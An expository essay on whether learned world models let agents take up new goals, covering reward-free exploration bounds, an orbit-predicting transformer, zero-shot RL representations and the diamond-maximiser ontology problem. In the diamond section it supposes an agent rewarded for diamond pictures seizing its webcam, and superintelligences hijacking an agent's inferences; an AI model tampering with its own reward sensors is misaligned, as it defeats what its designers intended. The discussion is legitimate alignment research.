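Chess pieces can be arranged in more than 10⁴⁰ ways, so an agent could not visit every state even once, let alone often enough to estimate probabilities. Practical systems instead describe each situation by a limited number of features, such as positions and speeds, and apply what they learn in one situation to others with similar features. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) studied agents that have d features for each combination of state and action. They found that how well such an agent can prepare for an unknown reward depends on what the features describe.

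In the favourable case, they describe the dynamics. The probability of each next state is a weighted sum of the features, and the agent has to learn the weights. It then needs about

d³H⁶ / ε²

episodes, however many states and actions there are. The guarantee covers every reward function that is itself a weighted sum of the same features.

In the unfavourable case, the features describe only how good the agent's options are. The optimal value function is a weighted sum of the features, but the dynamics need not be. This function gives the highest total reward the agent can still earn after taking a given action in a given state. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent exploring without rewards may then need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, where H is the number of steps in each episode, even in a deterministic world, where every action has a fixed result. For 50 steps, that is about 10¹⁵ episodes.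 They cite an earlier proof that a polynomial number is enough in the same deterministic worlds if the agent knows its reward. It was still an open problem when they wrote whether this also holds in worlds that involve chance.

The proof uses a kind of maze in which the agent goes left or right at each step. After H − 2 choices there are 2ᴴ⁻² routes, and only one leads to a special state, where one of two actions leads to the prize. Every wrong route gives the agent the same feedback, so without rewards it can only try one route after another. After 2ᴴ/100 episodes, it has at most a 4% chance of having found the special state. When the reward function arrives, it may reveal the right route, but not which of the two actions leads to the prize. An agent that has never been in the special state has to guess, so the overall chance of success is about 52% at best.

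An agent that receives rewards while exploring is much better off, because the value of every route depends on the same few weights. It learns something about those weights from each reward it collects, and so also learns about routes it has not tried.

A simulator also removes the difficulty, because it lets an agent query the result of any action in any state without first having to get there. In the maze, the agent could query the special state directly. For each step, Wang and colleagues' procedure picks d pairs of state and action whose features can be combined to give the features of all the others. It queries the simulator for the result of each pair, which takes dH queries over H steps, or 5,000 queries with 100 features and 50 steps. Once the agent has the reward function, it works backwards from the last step. It calculates the value of each of the d pairs from the reward and the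 value of the next state, then uses weighted sums to get the values of all the others.

A general world model could serve as a simulator of this kind, and so prepare an agent for a change of goal, only if it were right about the special state. An agent that had learned only from its own experience would almost certainly never have visited that state. The simulator helps because it already contains knowledge that would otherwise take 2ᴴ episodes to find. Programmers can write an exact simulator of a board game from its rules, but for most of the physical world, someone has to do experiments to find out what the simulator should predict.

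### The argument that full flexibility is expensive

More broadly, some people who work on AI see no reason to expect capable systems to be fully flexible about their goals, because flexibility trades off against efficiency. An agent whose objective is easy to replace needs a world model that keeps whatever might matter to any goal it could be given, and a planner that works out its actions afresh at every step, which takes a lot of computation. An agent trained for one goal can instead store the results of past planning as a policy, discard information the goal does not need, and use shortcuts that work only for that goal. Such an agent is cheaper to build and run, but it may do badly if its goal changes.

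The argument is about whether an agent can switch goals while it is running, not whether an agent can be designed for any goal. Given the same computing budget, an agent that makes metal goods will probably learn more about metallurgy and less about primes than an agent that searches for large prime numbers. Each may be excellent at its own work, but neither could take over the other's without further study.

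The results on reward-free exploration support part of this argument, since they show that preparing for every goal can take S times as much experience as preparing for one. They also suggest that preparing for a limited number of goals can take little extra experience, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. A large language model may be a practical example, since it learns from text by people with many different aims. It probably has some relevant knowledge for most goals a person would have, though perhaps not for very strange ones.

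Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept all of this, since the metalworking agent and the prime-hunting agent could both exist and be highly intelligent. The extra learning needed to switch goals counts only against the idea that competence is independent of goals, and only for an agent that gets its goal after it has learned.

Even there, the damage is limited if the agent can go back for more trials. Once it knows its goal, it can direct its exploration towards whatever the goal requires. At worst, it can discard its old records and start again, which takes about SAH²/ε² episodes. In the example, a new objective of this kind would therefore need at most roughly 10⁸ episodes, whereas preparing for all of them in advance would take 10¹¹. An agent that started from scratch at every change of goal would have used that many only after about a thousand changes. Preparing for everything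 makes sense mainly when the agent will have no second chance to explore, as when a clinical trial has ended.

Within this ceiling, some goals still require far more learning than others, even for agents that know their goals from the start and live in the same small world. Suppose an agent in the example only cares about which state it reaches after its first action. If it knows how much each state is worth, it needs about 25 trials of each of its 10 actions, or 250 episodes, to estimate their average rewards to within 0.2. A goal that depends on all 20 steps may take as many as 10⁸ episodes.

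The high figures are also worst cases. The proofs use mazes with no clues, where what the agent learns at one junction doesn't help at any other. Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call the exponential bound "too conservative" as a guide to more structured models, because it applies to a very large class of worlds. They studied an agent that starts with d known components of the dynamics and only has to learn how to weight them, like a forecaster who has several weather models and must learn how much to trust each. They proved that such an agent needs at most about H⁵d²/ε² episodes to prepare for any reward function, including rewards that are not weighted sums of features. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward-free exploration to kernel-based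 models, which can represent a wider range of relationships.

Real environments probably lie somewhere between the weather forecaster's problem and the maze. When a few regularities govern everything, as in much of physics, an agent that has learned them can take up a new goal with few further trials, provided its model covers that goal. Other outcomes depend on many largely unrelated facts, such as the combinations of a thousand different safes. Learning some of these facts reveals little about the others, so an agent that explores without a goal will probably miss the ones it later needs.

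## A model of planetary orbits that is asked about forces

A few regularities govern almost everything about the motion of the planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity, F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law applies far beyond orbits, so an agent that had learned it could take up many new objectives with little further learning, unlike an agent that had learned only Kepler's ellipses. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

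### Accurate orbits and inaccurate forces

The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets orbiting a star and each written out as a sequence of positions. The positions were a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the other half. A transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, was trained to predict each position from the ones before it. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

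The new objective was to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for the formula that best fits some data, to find out what law the predictions followed. The search could combine the masses and the distance by means of addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of test data. Two of them were

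F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The first formula does not include distance, and none of the five resembles Newton's law. To check that the task was feasible, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts a force from the two most similar examples with known forces. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

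A search that can put cosines inside cosines will find some contorted formula to fit even erratic predictions, and probably a different one for each sample. The strange formulas are therefore safer to read as evidence that the predictions did not closely follow an inverse-square law than as laws stored in the network. Another test supports this conclusion without any search for formulas. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planet's true state (its mass, relative position and relative velocity), and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

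### What the positions reveal

To calculate the force on a planet, an agent needs the planet's distance from its star and both masses. It can get the distance from their positions, and the star's mass from the size of the orbit and how long the planet takes to complete it. But the planet's own mass has almost no effect on these data, because a giant planet and a pebble in the same orbit would move in the same way. A model could therefore predict such orbits perfectly, and give every planet's acceleration, without containing the information needed to calculate the force on it.

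The tests allow for this. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest one in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. In the larger test, the fine-tuning data included two correct forces from every test system. Only the distance changes within a system, so an agent with the inverse-square law can calculate all the other forces from a single known one.

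A side experiment with language models shows how little work is then left. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lists of 450 positions of a planet, with a number attached to ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers. The prompt explained that the planet was orbiting a sun but not that the numbers were forces. In the example they print, the planet has the number 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when it is at (−26.06, −7.01), with the sun at (0, 0). The squared distance is 728.3, and multiplying it by the number gives 0.0212. Another point with a known number gives the same product. At (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is 656.5, the missing number should therefore be

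0.0212 / 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers were poor, although their training text must have stated Newton's law many times. The models seem not to have recognised that the law applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about current systems. But it suggests that an agent can have the knowledge an objective needs and still have to learn when to use it.

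### Why training to predict can lose a variable

Nothing in the orbit network's training rewarded it for keeping track of force. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in a perfect ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse using only geometry and timing, as Kepler did. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. But these bodies also move in ellipses, around their common centre of mass, so this training didn't reward keeping track of force either.

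The data contain the planets' accelerations, which show up as changes in the step from one position to the next, but the signal is faint. The Earth's step changes by about 0.015 astronomical units from one week to the next (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Vafa and colleagues rounded the positions to about 0.014 units, so a single change is hardly visible and the network would have to combine many of them. They cite earlier work in which a network trained on orbits yielded Newton's law of gravity after its designers had built his laws of motion into it. A network designed to find the missing knowledge could therefore learn it from orbits.

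A simpler test by Vafa and colleagues shows more clearly what information a network can drop. They trained five types of network on sequences of moves by a counter on a line of five positions. At each step, the counter randomly goes left, goes right or stays put, but it cannot move past either end. The three middle positions allow the same moves, so a network can predict which moves are possible next without telling those positions apart. All five types learned to predict a legal move every time. When they then had to learn arbitrary labels for the positions, all five were more likely to give two positions the same label if those positions allowed the same moves.

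The board game Othello produced a similar result. Networks trained on lists of moves from 20 million games predicted a legal next move more than 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned a network to draw the board that results from a list of moves. The drawings contained mistakes, but the mistaken board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

Training may not correct such mistakes in a transformer, even though two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a few turns later. A transformer has access to the whole list of moves at every turn, so it can work out what matters for that turn and discard the rest. This may partly explain why transformers did worse on the line of positions than networks that carry a running summary forward from step to step.

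Even so, learning to predict moves helped considerably with new objectives. In one test, the networks had to learn which colour had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves got 95.6% of the answers right, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The paper's main measure did not reflect this advantage. It scores how consistently a network gives the same answer for the same board and different answers for different boards. The pretrained transformer scored no better than the untrained one on the first (0.70 against 0.71) and worse on the second (0.62 against 0.84). Across all the networks, higher scores went with better results on new questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. But a network can evidently score badly on the measure and still hold knowledge that makes a new objective much easier to learn.

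### Models that are right only where it counts

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a name for a model that is accurate only as far as certain objectives require. They call it value equivalent to the real environment. Write p(s′ | s, a) for the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p̂(s′ | s, a) for the model's estimate. Let v(s′) be the total reward that an agent can expect from s′ onwards under some objective and policy. A model that gets the immediate rewards right is value equivalent for a set of such functions v if, for every v in the set and every state and action,

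Σ p̂(s′ | s, a)·v(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a)·v(s′),

where both sums run over all possible next states. The model has to get these averages right, but not the individual probabilities.

Suppose an action leads to state x with probability 0.2, to y with probability 0.3 and to z with probability 0.5. The training objective values x and y at 10 each and z at 0, so the action is worth 5. A model that gives x a probability of 0.5, y a probability of 0 and z a probability of 0.5 also values the action at 5. Its error is harmless until the agent gets a new objective that values only y, at 10. The action is then worth 3, but the model values it at 0, so the planner has no reason to try it.

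A model of a large world can have many errors of this kind. With 1,000 states, the model needs 1,000 probabilities for each action in each state. These must add up to one, and each value function in the set adds at most one more condition. Thirty value functions therefore leave at least 969 independent ways to vary the probabilities without changing any of the thirty averages, though no probability can be negative, which limits how far they can vary. Only a set of functions varied enough to fix all 1,000 probabilities would guarantee that the model is correct.

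A designer may have good reason to want such a model, because a network with limited capacity shouldn't waste it on details that don't affect the task. But good results on the old objectives don't show how well the model will do on a new one.

### A reward that averages to zero

Some agents are meant to avoid this problem by preparing for a wide range of rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that try to act well for a new reward without further training or planning. One of them, the forward-backward representation, describes each state s by a short list of d numbers, B(s), which serve as its features. A second list of d numbers, F(s, a, z), summarises what follows when the agent takes action a in state s, where z is a task vector that specifies what the agent is supposed to achieve. Multiplying F by the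 features of any state, number by number, and adding up the results estimates how often the agent will visit that state in future, with later visits counting for less.

When a reward function r arrives, the agent calculates the task vector as the average of reward times features:

z = average of r(s)·B(s) over the states in its data.

The agent then takes the action for which F(s, a, z)·z is highest. Its only information about its goal is the d numbers in z, and these can fail to capture the goal. An example with four equally common states, each with two features, shows how this can happen.

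| State | Features | Reward | Reward times features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | +1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Average | | | (0, 0) |

The task vector is (0, 0), the same as if there were no reward, so F(s, a, z)·z is zero for every action and the agent has no reason to prefer state 1 to state 2. The loss can also be partial. If the rewards were 3, 1, 0 and 0, the task vector would be (1, 0), and the agent would seek out states 1 and 2 equally, as if each had a reward of 2.

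This happens because states 1 and 2 have the same features. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) explains that the method guarantees the best policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features. A full-rank representation, with as many independent features as there are states, would avoid the problem. With the features (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, the task vector in the example becomes (¼, −¼, 0, 0), which preserves the whole reward. But full rank is practical only in small worlds, for much the same reason that exploring for every possible reward is so demanding.

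Merging two states harms the agent only if it can influence which of them it ends up in. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) restates a theorem that the method finds the best policy for any bounded reward, provided that F and B together predict future visits exactly and that each policy is the best one for its own task vector. In the example, exact prediction would require the agent to visit states 1 and 2 equally often in future, whatever it does next. That might be so if a coin toss decided between them. The rewards of +1 and −1 would then cancel out, so ignoring them would not reduce the agent's expected reward.

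The features a method learns and the tasks it practises on therefore affect which goals it can serve. Researchers usually train the agent on task vectors that point in random directions. Bendib and colleagues argue that most of these vectors reward things the agent can hardly affect, so all behaviour looks about equally good and the agent learns little. They instead took task vectors from stretches of recorded behaviour, which improved performance on new tasks by 20% on average. They note that benchmark tasks for simulated bodies, such as jumps and flips, resemble physically plausible behaviour that is likely to be in the data. The method would probably help less with an objective unlike anything in the recordings.

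Other methods don't obviously avoid the difficulty. Di Ventura and colleagues compared several in a simulated building with 104 locations and found that the sources of error differed but the total error was similar.

Even features of full rank are not enough for some objectives, because those objectives are not sums of rewards for individual states. Bagatella and colleagues give the example of an agent with one state and two actions, whose goal is to use both actions equally often. For any ordinary reward, the agent can do as well as possible by always taking the same action, so the standard method may never produce a policy that mixes the two. Their version adds a bonus for varied behaviour during training and then searches through the resulting policies. Suppose an objective depends smoothly on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. If training is exact, then for any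 such objective at least one of these policies is arbitrarily close to optimal, though it may be hard to find.

### Competent agents and rare events

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have a world model. This seems to leave less room for gaps like these, though the guarantee is weak for rare events. Even for a flawless agent (δ = 0) that can handle goals of up to n = 101 successive subgoals, the error bound allows the model to omit a transition that has probability P = 0.01.

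The reason lies in the goals that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* uses in its proof. The agent has to return to a certain state m times and take a certain action there each time. With its first move, it bets on whether a particular next state will follow at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent makes the likelier bet. As k increases, the bet switches at around the typical number of occurrences, roughly mP, so the agent's choices reveal P, the probability of that next state. Each return takes two subgoals and the first move takes one, so a goal with n subgoals has m = (n − 1)/2. For a flawless agent, the error bound is then √(P(1 − P)/m), the standard error of a frequency measured over m trials.

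With n = 101 there are 50 returns. An event with a probability of 0.01 has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of never occurring in those 50. An agent that knows the true probability will therefore bet that the event never happens, as will an agent that believes it is impossible. Their bets first differ at 69 returns, or at about 693,000 for an event with a probability of one in a million.

Taken literally, the definition of competence requires more than these bets reveal. The agent must come within a fraction δ of the best possible chance on every goal up to the given length, including goals that are almost certain to fail. Suppose it has a single attempt at either a transition with probability 0.01 or one with probability 0.001. If it believes both are impossible, it has no reason to choose the first, and the second gives it only a tenth of the best available chance. An agent that met the standard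 for every goal, with δ below 0.9, would therefore have to know a good deal about which rare events are more likely than others.

But nobody trains or tests an agent on every goal, and an agent that does well on most goals can fail badly on a few. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues, agents learned from random behaviour in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. As they got more data, they could handle longer goals with an average loss of no more than 4%, and the models recovered from them became more accurate. Yet they always failed completely at some goals, however much data they had and however long the goals were. A broadly competent agent can therefore still be ignorant of rare events.

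Richens and colleagues also proved that if we know only that an agent is perfect at goals settled by the next state, we can recover nothing definite about the transition probabilities from it. An agent may therefore choose well one step at a time without a model that would support longer plans.

The 2026 extension to partly observed worlds also covers agents that choose some of their moves at random, as long as δ is below one half. Its goals refer to the real states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the guarantee could fail. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent could be perfect at all such goals while knowing nothing about how the world changes. The orbit network was trained on a goal that referred only to observations, since it was scored on the positions it would observe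 next and never on the forces behind them.

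## Maximising diamond when the agent's picture of matter changes

An agent whose model includes forces, atoms and everything else that physics describes could still be unable to pursue a goal about one of these things if nothing linked the goal to the model's variables. The standard example is an agent that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) chose diamond because it seems physically clear what counts as diamond, and he gave the imaginary agent vast computing power, so any remaining difficulty should come from something other than a vague goal or a slow computer.

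The amount of diamond in the universe is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) with four other carbon atoms. The goal of maximising diamond would easily pass Yudkowsky's test of the paying aliens, since factories already make diamond from graphite and methane.

The definition is slightly imprecise, because it also counts the central atom in each molecule of neopentane, which is a gas rather than diamond. This is harmless because neopentane scores one point for every five carbon atoms, while nearly every atom in a large diamond scores a point, so a competent agent would still make diamond.

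### An agent that can only score what it senses

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a prediction of what its sensors will register, including a reward signal. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs that are shorter than l bits and run in less than time t. In the simplest case, where only the next action matters, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

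Σ w_p · r_p(a).

The sum runs over all programs p. The weight w_p reflects how short p is and how well it has predicted so far, and r_p(a) is the reward p predicts after action a.

To turn AIXI-tl into a diamond maximiser, a designer would have to replace r_p(a) with the amount of diamond that would exist after action a according to program p. But the programs don't output this number. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that the designer knows what the outputs mean because they have to match the bits from the agent's webcam, but has no general rule for interpreting anything else inside a program. One program might contain a simulation of every atom in an unknown format. Another might simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and predicts the next bit, in which case the designer would have to decode that civilisation's thoughts to find the amount of diamond.

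The designer could reward pictures of diamonds instead, since these are sense data. The agent would then have reason to take control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

AIXI-tl is only one design, and the orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible agent could have the goal. But Christiano thinks the limitation may be more general. According to an Arbital page, which notes that it may be misquoting him, he gives significant probability to only some goals being stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. One reason might be that such an agent has to retrain parts of itself, and can supervise this retraining adequately only if its goal is a direct function of sense data. In the comments, Christiano adds that useful algorithms may work by pursuing sensory goals, and that directing them to other ends may take a constant fraction of an agent's resources.

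If Christiano is right, an agent that wants diamond will always be somewhat less competent than one that wants pictures of diamond, which would contradict goal-independent competence. But he offers this as one of several possibilities, says we still understand them only vaguely, and has no experiment to support it.

### From atoms to nuclei

Arbital then describes a hypothetical agent whose designers can read its model. The model uses physics from about 1900, with atoms as the basic units of matter. It represents each atom by a number for its type, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. A short program can go through any future the agent considers and count the type-6 atoms that bond with exactly four other type-6 atoms. As long as the agent keeps this theory, it can pursue diamond about as readily as paperclips.

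The agent then discovers that atoms have parts. A carbon atom has a nucleus of six protons and a varying number of neutrons, surrounded by electrons. About 98.9% of natural carbon atoms have six neutrons (carbon-12), about 1.1% have seven (carbon-13), and roughly one in a trillion has eight (carbon-14, which is radioactive). If the new model lists only protons, neutrons and electrons, the old program finds no type-6 atoms and gives every future a score of zero. Someone has to translate the definition into the new model's terms, and some discoveries allow more than one translation.

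| Outcome | Under the atomic theory | After the discovery of nuclei |
|---|---|---|
| A crystal of pure carbon-12 | Every inner atom scores | The same, once "carbon" refers to nuclei with six protons |
| A crystal with a mixture of isotopes | Every inner atom scores | Depends on which isotopes count as carbon |
| A carbon-14 atom inside a diamond decays into nitrogen | Impossible | Loses five points if carbon-14 counts (the atom and its four neighbours), and none if it doesn't |
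| Helium nuclei fuse into carbon | Impossible | The agent has a new source of carbon |

The choice can affect what the agent does. If only carbon-12 counts, an atom in a natural diamond scores only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. This is true of about 94.6% (0.989⁵) of the atoms, so the agent would have some reason to separate the isotopes. But an unclear case does serious harm only if it yields more points for the same resources. An agent that counts carbon-14 has no reason to manufacture it, because each atom takes 14 protons and neutrons instead of 12.

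An agent may be unable to adopt the new theory at all. Arbital describes one such agent, AIXI-atomic, which considers only hypotheses about worlds made of basic, indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclei, its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself built from basic atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the world that contains this computer.

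An agent that could believe in nuclei would behave in the same way if its utility function gave every nuclear world the same score, c. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a nuclear world. The expected score of action a is then

0.999999 · c + 0.000001 · D(a),

where D(a) is the amount of diamond it expects if it lives in a world of basic atoms after all. Only the second term depends on the action. The agent would therefore give up any quantity of real diamond to gain one more atom of it in a world that almost certainly doesn't exist.

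### Carrying the goal into a new theory

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal automatically. His method applies to models with a finite number of states that the agent does not observe directly. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and the probability of each observation in each state.

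The method looks for two translations, one from new states to old (φ) and one from old states to new (φ⁻¹). Either may spread one state over several others, with a probability for each. With a good pair of translations, each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, for example, we could translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The method chooses the pair that makes these predictions, and the corresponding predictions of observations, as accurate as possible. It measures their errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score of a new state s is then the average score of the old states o that it translates into:

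U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o).

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The result below is the best of ten runs. The last column applies that translation to a different goal, in which the four old positions are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points.

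| New position | Translates into old position | Score if only the right end counts | Score if each step to the right adds a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the original goal, the translation does what most people would expect, and the agent goes to the right end. The result for the other goal is less clear, because the new scores rise by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and then 1, whereas equal steps of 0.75 might seem more natural. Neither model contains anything that makes one set of scores correct.

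Colthurst (2013) objected to the method on similar grounds. Suppose an agent wants to reach one end of a line, thinks the line has ten positions and then learns that it has a hundred. If each new position translates into one old position, positions 40 to 49 all get the same score, and the agent has no reason to move from 40 to 49. A commenter replied that the translation is probabilistic, so the scores need not stay level and then jump. That is true in the middle of the line, but it doesn't settle how much the score should change from one position to the next. Colthurst proposes giving the agent meta-preferences (preferences among utility functions), such as a preference for smooth or simple ones, but the designer would have to supply these as well.

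De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally feasible for large models. Even a model of 100 sites, each with or without a carbon atom, has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states. In practice, an agent may not need his method. Colthurst points out that the evidence for a new theory usually also suggests how to translate the old theory's terms into the new one's. For instance, the physicists who found six protons in the carbon nucleus already knew which of their samples were carbon.

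Carbon-14 shows why matching predictions may not be enough to choose a translation. Suppose the old model contains carbon atoms, which react like carbon and weigh 12 units, and nitrogen atoms, which react like nitrogen and weigh 14. Carbon-14 reacts like carbon but weighs 14. An agent with only chemical tests should translate it into carbon, and one with only a scale should translate it into nitrogen. If the agent has both and they are equally reliable, the two translations fit about equally well. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people can dispute even if they agree on every fact about its brain.

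### Whether different minds form the same concepts

A realistic agent would face this problem long before it discovered new physics. It would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings rather than atoms, and it would keep finding better ways to represent things. Each improvement could break the link between its goal and its model.

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes the general difficulty. People care about things like trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. The problem is to identify which variables in the world, or in someone else's model, correspond to the latent variables a person cares about. Some may correspond to nothing, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. But trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and studying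 one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien would probably notice the pattern.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, discussed in AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), generalises this idea. The hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds in the same environment would converge on roughly the same concepts. If so, any agent that understands matter well probably has a concept of diamond, and the designer only needs to find it.

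Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such a match is certain. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two sets of observations, and that each use latent variables to explain everything the two sets have in common. The first agent's latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- once we know its value, neither set of observations tells us anything more about the other;
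- either set of observations is enough on its own to determine its value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example of a natural latent. Two separate portions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can find it from either one. Once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about the motion of the molecules in one portion by observing the other. Wentworth and Lorell showed that the second agent's latent variables, whatever they are, determine the value of a natural latent. No other kind of latent variable has this guarantee. The second agent might use only the first set of observations as its latent variable, or only the second, so the guarantee can hold only if each set is enough on its own to determine the value. Their theorems still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

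The material of a crystal seems to meet the conditions approximately. Either half of a large diamond shows that the whole is a lattice of carbon atoms, and given that fact, the vibrations in the two halves are nearly independent. Whether a particular atom is carbon-14 does not meet the conditions, because it can't be inferred from the rest of the crystal. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, which may not help much if the second agent's model has billions of variables. However, Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a few examples, so the babies must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. A designer might likewise need only a few examples to identify a concept that the agent already has.

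Neural networks provide some evidence about how far concepts converge in practice. The platonic representation hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence is an effect of size. Researchers give two networks n matching inputs and compare the networks' representations, each a list of d numbers. For some common measures, the similarity expected by chance grows in proportion to d/n, so larger networks look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more chances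 to match by accident, since two networks with 12 layers have 144 pairs of layers and two with 48 have 2,304.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched, recalculated the similarity each time, and counted only similarity above the shuffled results. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the inputs then disappeared. The networks still matched on which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Chance has little effect on the nearest-neighbour measure. If each input has 10 nearest neighbours among 1,000 other inputs, unrelated networks will share about 1% of them, whatever the networks' size.

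This is only modest support for the hope that a designer could find a ready-made concept of diamond. Two networks might both place diamond close to quartz but draw the boundary of diamond differently, and an agent maximising diamond needs to know where that boundary is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also warns that the measures that survived the correction differ from the others in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that a network's training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity recur reliably across training runs. Networks with different objectives may therefore form concepts that match only in some respects.

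*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two networks represent the same thing in the world. Most of the evidence comes from networks that process images or text, but a diamond maker would need a model that predicts the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such models as largely unexplored.

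### Missing knowledge or missing specification

The diamond maker may not know where its model represents diamond, which is a fact about the model that someone could discover. It also needs to know whether to count carbon-14 as carbon. No experiment could settle that, so the designer has to decide it or give the agent a rule for deciding.

The same distinction appears in the definition of learning cost, K(U, M, ε), which depends on a function U that scores outcomes. After the discovery of nuclei, the old U no longer scores the outcomes that the new model describes, so the learning cost is undefined, not infinite. Once someone chooses between "nuclei with six protons" and "nuclei with six protons and six neutrons", U scores every outcome again, and the agent needs little further knowledge to pursue it.

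*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, suggests two ways to find diamond in a model whose general structure the designers understand. The first is to search for anything that fits a description, such as clusters of six, six and six smaller things, each bound to four similar clusters in a tetrahedron. This search could be repeated after every change of theory. The second is to look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Christiano pointed out that the second method is risky if the agent is advanced enough to model distant superintelligences. Such a superintelligence could make itself the most probable cause of the agent's sense data by simulating agents that cannot tell themselves apart from the real one.

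Either method might find several candidates. The article recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant, but the agent would then need to find the programmers in its new model, which is the same problem.

A designer could instead give the agent a rule in advance. A review in the comments on *The Pointers Problem* sketches an agent that starts with a loose theory of what exists and considers only hypotheses that come with a translation into that theory. The agent then scores any new state by scoring its translation. But the designer has to make the first theory loose enough to fit physics nobody has discovered yet.

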